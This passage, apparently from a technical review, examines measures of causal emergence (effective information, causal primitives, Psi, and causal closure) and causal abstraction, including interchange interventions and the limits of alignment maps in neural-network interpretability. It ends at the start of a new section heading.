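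They also designed systems with a single contributing macroscale. In a cycle where the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is, merging a few neighbouring states brings no gain, but merging the whole cycle removes all the noise. They used such cycles to build seven-state systems in which only one of the 877 groupings contributes.

This version no longer checks whether a macroscale's forecasts are correct. Jansma and Hoel report that the check made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data. It can make a difference in other cases, such as the altered four-state chain, which has a CP of 0.38 at the microscale and 0.89 when grouped into A and B. Without the check, the method scores the grouping higher even though its forecasts are wrong.

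### The cost of searching and a shortcut

A system with only 20 states has more than 50 trillion possible groupings. For larger systems, Jansma and Hoel use a greedy search, which tries merging every pair of macrostates, keeps the merger that gives the highest CP, and repeats. They run it from several promising first mergers, because the best first step may not lead to the best scale.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, avoid the search by using singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a matrix into independent directions. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix transmits along it. If every state leads with certainty to its own distinct next state, all the singular values are 1. If two states have identical rows, at least one singular value is 0, because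 the matrix does not transmit the difference between them.

The method subtracts the average of all the singular values from the average of the non-zero ones. The even eight-state chain has two singular values of 1 and six of 0, so the averages are 0.25 and 1, and the estimated emergence is 0.75. The rise in CP for the same chain is 0.82. Noise usually makes the zero values slightly positive, so the user must choose a threshold below which values count as zero. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to a small network of logic gates, a threshold of 0.2 gave an estimate of 0.69, close to the 0.75 they had found without noise.

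Their theoretical link to EI is weak. If Γ is the sum of the singular values and n the number of states, they prove that EI lies between log₂ Γ − log₂ n and 2 log₂ Γ. But Γ never exceeds n, so the lower bound is never above 0, which is uninformative because EI cannot be negative. The better evidence is that EI and log Γ rise together in their simulations.

The estimate can also exceed any gain a real macroscale could produce. For the six AND gates, the method correctly finds eight non-zero singular values, one for each state of the best macro description. Their average is 2.55, which gives an estimated gain of 2.23. But no transition matrix has an average above 1, and the actual eight-state matrix raises the average from 0.32 to 1. Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that this can happen because removing the small singular values leaves a matrix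 whose entries may be negative and whose rows need not sum to 1. Such a matrix doesn't yet describe a system with fewer states. To get that description, the original states still have to be sorted into groups.

Hoel adapts the method by discarding the largest singular value, which is at least 1 in every Markov chain, and comparing each of the others with their average. The top-heavy system then has one positive contribution (0.61), and the system with intermediate structure has three (0.49, 0.06 and 0.06). The shortcut distinguishes the two systems, but it overstates the gains along the path, which were 0.27 and 0.13.

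### Whether the revision escapes the distribution objection

Aaronson objected that causal emergence appears only because Hoel resets the weights on the states when moving to a macroscale. Jansma and Hoel reply that the existence of emergence in the revised theory does not depend on the choice of weights, and that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply.

The definitions allow a direct test. Putting the entropy formulas for determinism and degeneracy into the definition of CP gives

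CP = [H(next) − H(next | present)] / log₂ n = I(present; next) / log₂ n.

CP is therefore mutual information divided by the logarithm of the number of states, whatever the weights. If the macro weights are the ones that the micro intervention produces, the data processing inequality prevents the mutual information from rising. Any gain in CP must then come from the smaller divisor. The even eight-state chain illustrates this:

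| Description | Weights on A and B | Information (bits) | Divisor | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microstates | 7/8 and 1/8 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Macrostates | 7/8 and 1/8 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Macrostates | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The divisor accounts for 0.36 of the total rise of 0.82, and resetting the weights accounts for the other 0.46. Jansma and Hoel are right that a gain remains when the weights match, but the macrostate carries no more information than before.

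The same is true of Hoel's main evidence that the revision captures cases EI misses. His example is a chain with two groups of four states, in which the system never leaves its group and moves at random within it. With the matching weights Hoel uses at both scales, each scale carries 1 bit, so EI shows no emergence, while grouping raises CP from 1/3 to 1. Hoel then gradually makes each state more likely to lead back to itself. Halfway through, the microscale carries 1.45 bits and the macroscale still carries 1. Grouping loses almost a third of the information, yet it raises CP from 0.48 to 1. In Jansma and Hoel's six-state example, multiplying each score by log₂ n shows that the "especially informative" grouping carries about 1.33 bits and the microscale about 1.63.

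Merging states raises CP only if the information falls by a smaller proportion than log₂ n does, so not every merger raises it, as the grouping that scored 0.13 shows. With matched weights, a gain in CP therefore means that the coarse description uses its states more efficiently. Liu and Zhang describe a similar ratio in computational mechanics, an older theory that groups histories with the same predicted future. Their ratio, which they call predictive efficiency, is the information about the future per bit of stored memory. Hoel wants to separate causally relevant scales from convenient compressions, and a ratio of this kind does not obviously do so.

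Hoel argues that a score meant to compare scales should not depend on how many states each one has, and therefore divides by size. EI can fall at a macroscale just because fewer states are left, even if every remaining cause has become perfectly reliable. This is a fair reason to use CP to measure the average quality of causal relations, but a weaker reason to treat a rise in CP as additional causation, since the division removes the factor that measures how many distinctions those relations preserve. Liu and Zhang argue that a claim of emergence must specify both the property that improves and the coarse-graining that improves it, because different choices can lead to different conclusions. Their paper discusses EI and singular values, not CP, but the general argument applies here, since pairing the states in the six-state example improves CP and worsens EI.

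Hoel has a stronger reply in the version of CP that uses sufficiency and necessity directly, without a logarithm or divisor. Averaged over all transitions of the even eight-state chain, sufficiency plus necessity minus 1 is 1/7 at the microscale. For A and B it is 1, even with weights of 7/8 and 1/8, because A always leads to A and nothing else does. This gain survives Aaronson's objection. It arises because both the cause and the effect are now coarser, so unpredictable movement within A no longer lowers the score, but the coarser description does not help predict which of the seven states comes next.

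Comolatti and Hoel tested how far such gains depend on the weights. They used 16 microstates in two groups of eight, with the system always crossing from one group to the other, and tried three weightings: the system's long-run frequencies, equal weights, and weights that include only states close to the actual one. They prefer the third. Equal weights can give absurd results if the model includes remote possibilities. If a plant dies because a friend forgot to water it, the Queen of England's failure to water it counts as a cause too. Causal emergence appeared under all three weightings for most measures. The exception was EI with the long-run frequencies, which is ordinary mutual information and showed no emergence on average. They reply that mutual information is not a measure of causation, because it depends on how varied the system's behaviour happens to be. A ring of components that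 copy one another has no mutual information if they all stay in the same state, even though each one still controls the next.

### What is left for macro causes to do

According to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, a macrostate has no causal role if its microstate is sufficient to cause the effect, unless the effect has two full causes at once. If the argument is applied at every level, all causal power would "drain away" to the lowest one.

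Hoel's original theory reversed this argument. If a macroscale had higher EI than the microscale, the microscale lost its causal role, even when the macrostates merged states with different consequences. Hoel now calls that result counterintuitive. In the revised theory, the microscale keeps its own score and each macroscale adds its gain. For the top-heavy system with two groups, the microscale contributes 0.14 and the coarser scales add another 0.27. Hoel accepts that the macrostates are reducible to microstates but holds that the gains are not.

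This accounting is unlikely to persuade someone who accepts Kim's premises. The gain of 0.27 comes from dividing the same 0.41 bits by 1 instead of 3, and it is hard to see that as causal work that the microstates don't do. Jansma and Hoel also say that the gains across all groupings do not generally add up to the maximum CP, so the contributions are not literally shares of a fixed total.

A better answer is that a macrostate can be necessary for an effect when a microstate is only sufficient. In the even eight-state chain, being in state 1 is sufficient but not necessary for the system to stay in A, whereas being in A is both. If a cause is what makes the difference to whether an effect happens, A is a better candidate for the cause than state 1, and the microstate does not exclude it. If a cause is what physically produces the effect, the microstate is still the only cause. Hoel's measures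 concern difference-making, so they can show that macro causes are not redundant as difference-makers, but not whether anything above the microscale produces its effects.

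## Information in the whole that is missing from the parts

In Hoel's theories, the question is whether groups of a system's states are better causes than the states themselves. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) offers a rival definition, which applies to a macro variable computed from the system's parts, such as switches or neurons. The variable is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries alone. This is called emergence of order 1, and emergence of order k requires that no group of k or fewer parts carries the information. The definition uses the same probabilities for the macro variable and the parts, so it avoids Aaronson's objection to resetting the weights.

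### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The definition relies on partial information decomposition, a framework that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010 to sort the information that several sources carry about a target. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, explain it with a pair of eyes. Colour is redundant information, because it remains when either eye closes. Depth is synergistic, because it comes from combining the two images. Unique information comes from only one source, like an object at the far left that only the left eye can see. For two sources,

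I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂.

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the inputs are independent and each is on half the time, the output is also on half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning that the first input is on doesn't help predict the output, because the second is still equally likely to be on or off. Each input alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the output, while both together give 1 bit. As long as no component can be negative, the redundant and unique components must be 0, and the whole bit is synergy.

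Few cases are so clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. The inputs of an AND gate together carry 0.81 bits about its output, and each alone carries 0.31. The equations don't settle whether those are the same 0.31 bits or different ones:

| Gate and rule for redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, either rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND, smaller single-input amount is redundant | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
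| AND, independent inputs have no redundancy | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The first rule is called minimum mutual information. The second is used in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, which applies the decomposition to EI. When an experimenter sets every combination of inputs equally often, the inputs are independent, so the method counts no redundancy. Synergy is then the EI of all the inputs together minus the sum of their separate EIs. This difference is never negative. The same paper notes that the usual axioms for the decomposition contradict one another with four or more variables. Varley and Hoel list many proposed redundancy measures and find no accepted "gold standard".

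Rosas and colleagues prove results that hold for any decomposition with a few basic properties, so they don't have to choose a measure. The main result is that a system can have an emergent macro variable if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future.

### Psi and the parity of two switches

The number of components grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts, so testing the definition directly is impractical for large systems. Rosas and colleagues therefore propose a simpler test for a macro variable V and parts Xⱼ:

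Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V next).

Psi (Ψ) is the information that the macro variable carries about its own next value, minus the sum of the information each part separately carries about that value. If Psi is positive, the macro variable is emergent under any decomposition with the required properties.

One of their examples needs only two switches. The macro variable is parity, which is whether the number of switches that are on is even or odd. Suppose parity stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step, and the system moves to a random state with the resulting parity. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the next parity has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the present parity reduces this to 0.47 bits. Parity therefore carries 0.53 bits about its own future. A single switch carries no information about the next parity, because the other switch is equally likely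 to make the number odd or even. So Ψ = 0.53 − 0 − 0 = 0.53. With three switches, Ψ is the same and no pair of switches carries any information about the next parity either, so the emergence is of order 2.

Parity predicts no better than the full microstate. Anyone who knows the positions of both switches can work out the parity, so the full microstate carries the same 0.53 bits. Psi compares the macro variable with the parts taken separately, and the data processing inequality still applies to the parts taken together. Mediano and colleagues' claim that emergent features have more predictive power than their constituent parts holds only for parts taken one at a time, or in groups of up to k. Under Hoel's original theory, this system has no emergence, because the EI is 0.53 bits for both the four states and the two parities.

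The result also depends on what counts as a part. If we describe the same two switches by their parity and the position of the first switch, parity becomes one of the parts and Psi falls to 0. Mediano and colleagues accept this, and argue that a theory about wholes and parts ought to give a different answer when the parts change. That is reasonable where the parts are obvious, as with birds in a flock, but less so for brain recordings, where each electrode may pick up a mixture of sources.

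### What the whole predicts

Rosas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "downward causation", the macro variable predicts the future of a particular part. In "causal decoupling", it predicts a collective property, such as its own next value. The parity system is a pure case of decoupling, because even knowing the positions of both switches doesn't help predict the next position of either one.

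Integrated information decomposition separates these cases by dividing up the future as well as the present. For two parts, information of any of the four types can become any of the four, which gives 16 components. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with three pairs of switches. In the first pair, the second switch copies the first one's previous position. In the second pair, the first switch becomes the XOR of both and the other moves at random. The third pair always preserves parity. An older measure, which subtracts each part's information about its own future from the total, gives 1 bit for all three, but the decomposition identifies them as transfer, downward causation and decoupling, respectively.

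Psi does not detect the second case. The present parity determines the next position of the first switch, but the other switch moves randomly, so the next parity is unpredictable and Psi for parity is 0. Rosas and colleagues use a separate test for downward causation, which does detect this case. "Downward causation" is a strong term for the effect, because an ordinary XOR gate connected to both switches would produce it.

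### The first demonstrations

The researchers tested Psi on three systems in the 2020 paper. The first was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns, called particles, keep their form. The researchers set two particles on a collision course on a grid of 225 cells and ran the rules for 1,000 steps. Their macro variable recorded which types of particle were present, but not where. Psi was 0.58, so the particle types carried more information about the outcome than the total from adding up what each cell carried separately. But a single cell is a weak predictor, since a particle covers several cells and may start in different places. The rules are deterministic, so the full grid would have predicted the outcome exactly.

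The second system was a simulated flock of ten birds, each of which steered towards the centre of the flock, away from its nearest neighbour and in the same direction as the birds around it. The macro variable was the flock's centre of mass. Psi was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately. When they avoided one another strongly, the flock broke up and its centre became hard to predict. When they didn't avoid one another at all, the centre was easy to predict, but Psi was negative.

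The third test used recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque reaching for objects. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate the wrist's position from the recordings and used its output as the macro variable. They didn't use the wrist's actual position because the electrodes don't capture all the activity that determines it, and any smoothly changing quantity unrelated to the recordings would get a positive Psi just by predicting itself. Psi was 1.275 over 8 milliseconds and stayed positive up to about 0.2 seconds. It was significantly lower for a decoder trained on shuffled wrist positions, which suggests that smooth signals alone did not produce the result.

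### Why Psi can be negative, and a correction

The flock without avoidance got a negative score because its birds moved alike. Psi subtracts the information each part carries, so if ten parts share the same information, Psi subtracts it ten times.

A negative Ψ doesn't rule out emergence, as a small change to the parity system shows. Suppose every switch has a lamp, the lamps are either all red or all blue with equal probability, and their colour never changes. Suppose also that parity is now preserved without error. A macro variable that records colour and parity carries 2 bits about its own future, and each switch with its lamp carries 1 bit about that future, the colour. For n switches, Ψ = 2 − n, which is 0 for two switches and −8 for ten. But for any number of switches, one bit, the parity, is available only from all of them together.

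Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the excess back in stages. The first correction is

Ψ + (n − 1)R,

where R is the information that all n parts share about the macro variable's next value. For the switches with lamps, this gives 2 − n + n − 1 = 1 bit, the correct answer. Later stages correct for information shared by smaller groups. The researchers repeated the flock simulations and also analysed films of real fish, in six schools of ten:

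| System | Psi | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Flock, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Fish schools | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The full correction also changed the ranking of the flocks. The rigid flock, which had the lowest Psi, now scored highest, a result Sas and colleagues call unexpected.

The corrected score requires a redundancy measure, which the original Psi was designed to avoid. Sas and colleagues use minimum mutual information, which can count information as shared just because the amounts are equal. Suppose two independent switches never change position, and the macro variable records both positions. Psi is correctly 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. But because each switch carries 1 bit, the measure counts 1 bit as shared, and the corrected score includes 1 bit of synergy that doesn't exist. With ten such switches, the error is 9 bits. Sas and colleagues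 justify their choice on the grounds that the measure takes little computation and agrees with other measures in systems whose variables are normally distributed. Fish in a school move alike, so much of their information is probably shared. But unlike a positive Psi, a positive corrected score doesn't guarantee emergence under every decomposition.

### Recordings and interventions

All three demonstrations estimated Psi from observed behavior. Hoel holds that a causal analysis should not use observed frequencies, so by his standard these estimates measure prediction rather than causation. For example, a recording of the ring of copying components contains no mutual information if they all stay in the same state, even though they are still copying one another.

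Mediano and colleagues reply in their review that the formulas accept probabilities from either interventions or recordings. If the probabilities come from interventions, and some standard assumptions hold, the results are causal in Pearl's sense. If they come from recordings, the results are causal only in the economist Clive Granger's weaker sense, in which one variable's past helps to predict another. Mediano and colleagues add that the two senses coincide when researchers have measured all the relevant variables. But the system also has to visit enough of its states. The ring, for example, has no hidden variables, yet a recording of it can still reveal nothing.

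Rosas and colleagues object that setting every state equally often can give weight to transitions that the system never makes in practice. It also requires exact knowledge of the transition matrix, which researchers don't have for a monkey's brain. Psi is more practical because it needs only recordings and a candidate macro variable, but it supports a weaker claim about causes.

As a compromise, partial EI decomposition fits a model to recordings and then intervenes on the model. Its developers used a machine-learning model that forecasts air quality to extract causal links between monitoring stations. Those links describe the model, and they hold for the atmosphere only if the model also responds correctly to combinations of conditions that rarely or never occur in the data.

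### Claims of emergence in AI

AI researchers often use "emergence" loosely, for example to describe a team of AI agents that outperforms each of its members. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that without a shared criterion nobody can compare or properly dispute such claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. Psi is one of their three tests. The other two measure the synergy between pairs of parts and the unique information in a chosen macro variable. They cite measurements in language models and groups of agents, and apply the idea to people working with an AI assistant.

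In that last case, users improved on their solo performance even on questions that the assistant could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas infer synergy because neither partner's separate answers account for the gain. By their definition, a well-timed hint is enough for emergence, even if it only reminds users of something they already knew but did not show in their solo answers.

Riedl and Rosas also respond to the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They say that researchers can keep using these measures, but that only the decomposition shows whether a measure is picking up synergy or redundancy. Another objection is that language models, teams of agents and human-AI pairs work too differently for one concept to cover them all. Riedl and Rosas answer that this is an empirical question, which depends on whether predictions carried over from one field to another succeed. Critics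 can also point out that other frameworks, such as causal abstraction, already identify macro variables. Riedl and Rosas regard these frameworks as complementary, because the frameworks don't distinguish synergistic information from other kinds.

They concede that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, a layer or something in between. That choice alone can determine whether Psi is positive, as it did with the two switches, so a claim of emergence in a network means little without a definition of the parts.

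Their criterion gives "emergence" a testable meaning, but it is a poor guide to which macro variables are dependable. Riedl and Rosas themselves describe redundant information as robust and synergistic information as fragile. An observer who misreads one of ten switches gets the parity wrong. If the switches nearly always agree, a majority vote gives the right answer even with several misreadings, although its Psi is well below zero.

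## When a macro description can stand in for the micro one

A description can score well on effective information, CP or Psi and still make wrong forecasts. Anyone who wants to use a macro description without looking at the microstate needs to know whether it gives the same answers as the full description.

### Lumpability

For a Markov chain, the test is lumpability. A grouping is lumpable if all the microstates in a group have the same probability of moving to each group. They can still differ in how they move among individual states, as in this chain:

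| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

State 1 can move to state 2, but state 2 never moves to state 1. But both have a 0.2 chance of moving to state 3, so if we group them, the chance of leaving the pair is 0.2 whichever of the two states the system is in. This grouping therefore passes the test, and the other two pairs fail. For the information figures below, we assume that the system has run long enough to spend a third of its time in each state.

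| Pair grouped | Chance of staying in the pair, from each member | Bits about the next group, from the present group | Bits about the next group, from the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 and 1 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The system can enter the pair of states 1 and 3 only through state 3, so a system that has just arrived is certain to stay for another step. After that step, its chance of staying is 92 per cent. A two-state model has to use one figure, 90 per cent, in both cases. To do better, it would have to track how long the system had been in the pair, although the original chain needs no memory.

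A two-state model that groups states 2 and 3 appears accurate to someone who only observes the system. The system enters the two states equally often, remains equally likely to be in either, and has an 80 per cent chance of staying in the pair at every step. But if an experimenter puts the system in state 2, it always stays in the pair for the next step, while from state 3 it stays only 60 per cent of the time. Probability theorists call such a grouping weakly lumpable, because the two-state model is right only for certain starting conditions. The grouping of states 1 and 2 is strongly lumpable, so its two-state model is right from any starting condition.

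Searching for strong causes can easily lead to the wrong pair. With equal weights, CP is 0.36 for the three states and 0.40 when we group 1 and 3, so that grouping would count as a gain under Jansma and Hoel's method, which doesn't check forecasts. The only strongly lumpable pair has a CP of 0.12. But strong lumpability isn't enough either, because grouping every state together always satisfies it and is uninformative. Liu and Zhang make this point about consistency conditions in general, and they treat validity and improvement as separate requirements for a coarse-graining.

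### Levels that predict themselves

Many processes depend on more than their present state. For such processes, computational mechanics, a theory associated with James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi, groups whole histories. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at random but never flashes red twice in a row. It has infinitely many possible histories but only two causal states. After green, either colour is equally likely, and after red, the next flash must be green. The causal states and the transitions between them form the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine), the smallest model that predicts the process as well as its entire past does.

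*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses these machines to decide when a macro level is self-contained. Let X be the micro process and Z a macro process computed from it. One machine groups the histories of Z by what they imply about Z's future, and a second groups the histories of X by what they imply about Z's future. If the two machines match, knowing X's history doesn't improve predictions of Z's future beyond what Z's own history allows. The paper then calls Z causally closed and compares it to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on a and b but not on the electrons in the transistors.

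They prove that causal closure is equivalent to a condition on information:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

In the three-state chain, grouping states 1 and 2 meets this condition, because the current group and the current state each give 0.11 bits of information about the next group. Grouping states 2 and 3 doesn't, because the current state gives 0.27 bits and the current group only 0.11.

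A weaker condition, computational closure, requires Z's ε-machine to be a coarse-graining of X's, so that grouping the data and then building the machine gives the same result as building the machine and then grouping its states. When Z depends only on the present microstate, causal closure implies computational closure, but the reverse can fail. For example, grouping 2 and 3 is computationally closed because the resulting two-state machine is a grouping of the original three causal states, but it loses a difference that affects the grouped process's future. In general, strongly lumpable groupings of causal states give causal closure, while weakly lumpable ones guarantee only computational closure. That weaker guarantee can fail when a disturbance moves the system away from its usual mix of states.

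One worked example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the left chamber loses one with probability 0.75q, whichever 30 they are. The number on the left is therefore causally closed, and a simulation can forecast it using 41 states instead of about a trillion. Closed levels can also be nested. In a network of tightly linked communities, both a random walker's community and the size of that community can be closed.

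Another case is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose connections store several patterns of activity. Each pattern has a score that measures how closely the current activity matches it. The full set of scores determines every neuron's probability of being on at the next step, so it predicts future scores as well as the states of all the neurons do. This works because the network's connections are built from the same patterns. Researchers compute a language model's score along an activation direction in much the same way, but choosing a direction in a trained model doesn't guarantee that the scores will predict their own future as well as the full activations do.

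The condition on information comes from an earlier idea. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, look for macro processes that behave like dynamical systems "in their own right", with laws of their own. They measure how far a process falls short of this by its dynamical dependence, the information that the microscopic past adds once the macroscopic past is known:

I(past of X; next Z | past of Z).

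This measure is 0 bits for the pair 1 and 2, and 0.16 bits for the pair 2 and 3. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had proposed a similar measure and suggested searching for the macro variables that minimise it. It also noted that several variables may be independent of the microscale when taken together, but less so when taken individually. For example, a planet's position and velocity together predict its path, but its position alone does not.

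Pure noise passes these information tests trivially, because nothing in the past predicts it at either level. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare machines as well. Noise, like a variable that never changes, has a single causal state, so it performs no computation of its own. They apply the same distinction to parity, meaning whether the number of "on" cells is even or odd, in two simple grids of on-off cells. One update rule always makes that number even, whatever the starting pattern, so parity carries no information. The other rule preserves the starting parity and so stores one bit.

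Using these tests on data is harder. In early 2024, Zhang and colleagues noted that researchers had applied dynamical independence only to linear systems. Rosas and colleagues say their main limitation is estimating large ε-machines. They also warn that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if the micro description leaves out nothing relevant. *Emergence*, a 2025 review of the concept across several sciences, finds it unclear how closure relates to novelty, which many people take to be the point of calling something emergent. Closure does show that a level can be used without looking below it, whether or not anything about the level is new.

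### Two routes to the same answer

Lumpability says that two routes lead to the same place. We can let the system take a step and then group the result, or group first and let the macro model take the step. Causal abstraction extends this requirement to interventions. In Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), a causal model consists of variables, an equation for each variable that depends on others in the model, and a list of allowed interventions. One map, τ, turns micro states into macro states, and another, ω, turns micro interventions into macro ones. The macro model is faithful if, for every allowed intervention i,

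τ(outcome of i in the micro model) = outcome of ω(i) in the macro model.

Mathematicians draw the two routes as a square of arrows and say the diagram commutes when both routes give the same result. When the models involve chance, both routes must give the same probabilities.

A macro model is valid only for a stated set of interventions. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The macro model keeps the three group totals and the winner. Running an advertisement and then counting the votes gives the same probabilities as running it in the macro model. But if the experimenter can also fix voter 3's vote, it isn't clear which intervention on the group totals would correspond to this.

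Beckers and Halpern also warn against replacing several variables with their sum if equal sums can have different effects. The total-cholesterol example shows the problem in numbers. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50, and ignore the smaller components, so that the total is 170. Let an invented risk score be LDL minus HDL, which gives 70. We can raise the total to 190 in two ways:

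| Intervention | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 50 | 170 | 70 |
| Raise LDL by 20 | 140 | 50 | 190 | 90 |
| Raise HDL by 20 | 120 | 70 | 190 | 50 |

A macro model that contains only the total has to give one answer for "set the total to 190". The average, 70, is wrong in both cases, and Eberhardt and Lee object to this kind of answer. One solution is to keep LDL and HDL as separate variables. Another is to use LDL minus HDL, since in this invented model every way of raising the difference by 20 has the same effect on risk. A third is to allow only treatments that change only LDL, so that a change in the total always produces an equal change in risk.

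*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for grouping values of a variable. The values may have the same effects, or their causes may always produce them in the same proportions. States 1 and 2 of the three-state chain have the same effect on which group comes next. States 2 and 3 have different effects, but the system always produces them in equal proportions when it operates normally. The second kind of grouping can support good forecasts but still mislead someone who intervenes on the variable directly.

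Perfect agreement between the two models does not determine which micro variables correspond to each macro variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a stricter notion, constructive abstraction, does this by assigning each macro variable its own block of micro variables. The blocks do not overlap, and some micro variables may be left over. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) show that this notion and several others are forms of the same two-route equation. They also propose a stronger version that requires each macro mechanism to correspond to a particular arrangement of micro mechanisms, so matching the overall results of interventions is not enough. They leave open how often real examples meet this requirement.

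### When the answers nearly match

Few macro descriptions of real systems pass exactly. An approximate abstraction lets the two routes disagree slightly, and its error is the size of the disagreement. If d measures the distance between two outcomes,

error = average over allowed i of d(τ(micro outcome of i), macro outcome of ω(i)).

A cautious user would judge the macro model by its largest error instead of its average error. In the altered four-state chain, for example, the macro model's probability of staying in A is 3.3 percentage points too low for states 1 and 2 and 6.7 points too high for state 3. The average error is therefore 4.4 points, and the largest is 6.7.

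The error also depends on the starting point and the time span. If the system is equally likely to start in any of A's three states, the macro forecast is exact after one step but about 8 points too high after twenty. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the interventions, weights and time span used to calculate it.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for such tests because researchers can read and set every activation exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks as understandable algorithms. Its main tool is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity from another input.

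Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A possible macro model computes whether the left pair matches and then whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results. The base input is cat–cat and dog–dog, and the source input is cat–fox and dog–owl. The correct output is "yes" for both inputs, since both pairs match in the first and neither matches in the second.

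Researchers then run the network on the base input but replace the activity that supposedly represents "the left pair matches" with the activity from the source input. In the macro model, the left pair now fails to match while the right pair still matches, so the output should change to "no". If the network also outputs "no", that is good evidence for the macro model, because neither input alone would have produced that answer. Geiger and colleagues measure how close an approximate abstraction is by its interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps in which the network and the macro model agree.

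A network rarely represents a variable in a dedicated set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and then convert the result back into ordinary activity. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains the map to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. The map is often a rotation, which assumes that the network represents the variable along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps.

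### Maps that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove under some technical assumptions that if the map from network to algorithm has no limits, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each input produces a distinct pattern of activity in every layer, that every layer has some pattern that can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to represent the algorithm's steps.

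The first two assumptions show why such a map can exist. Since every input produces a distinct pattern of activity in the network, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that activity and compute the value of any macro variable. After the swap, it can set the activity to a pattern that produces the required output. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce the right output.

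Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on a small network that solved the matching-pairs task. With rotations, the macro variables seemed easy to find in the early layers and harder to find in the third. With a more flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map still reached over 80 per cent accuracy on versions of the network with random, untrained weights.

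A repeat of the experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and the correct answer was the recipient's name. Only the two larger of the four models learned to do this. Flexible maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and they reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. An untrained model can't do the task, so it can't be using the algorithm to solve it. A high score from a flexible map is therefore very weak evidence about how a network works.

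One response is to require a map to work on new inputs. When the researchers trained and tested maps on different sets of names, accuracy was low, which suggests that the maps had memorised particular names. But the maps had generalised to test examples that used familiar names, so testing on unseen data helps only if the data differ from the training data in relevant ways, such as by using new names.

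Another response is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say it does not let them formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, but it describes small networks that clearly do so after being trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Allowing only linear maps could therefore miss real variables. Simplicity also does not guarantee a unique answer, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that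 several alignment maps can connect the same network and macro model.

### False variables from linear maps

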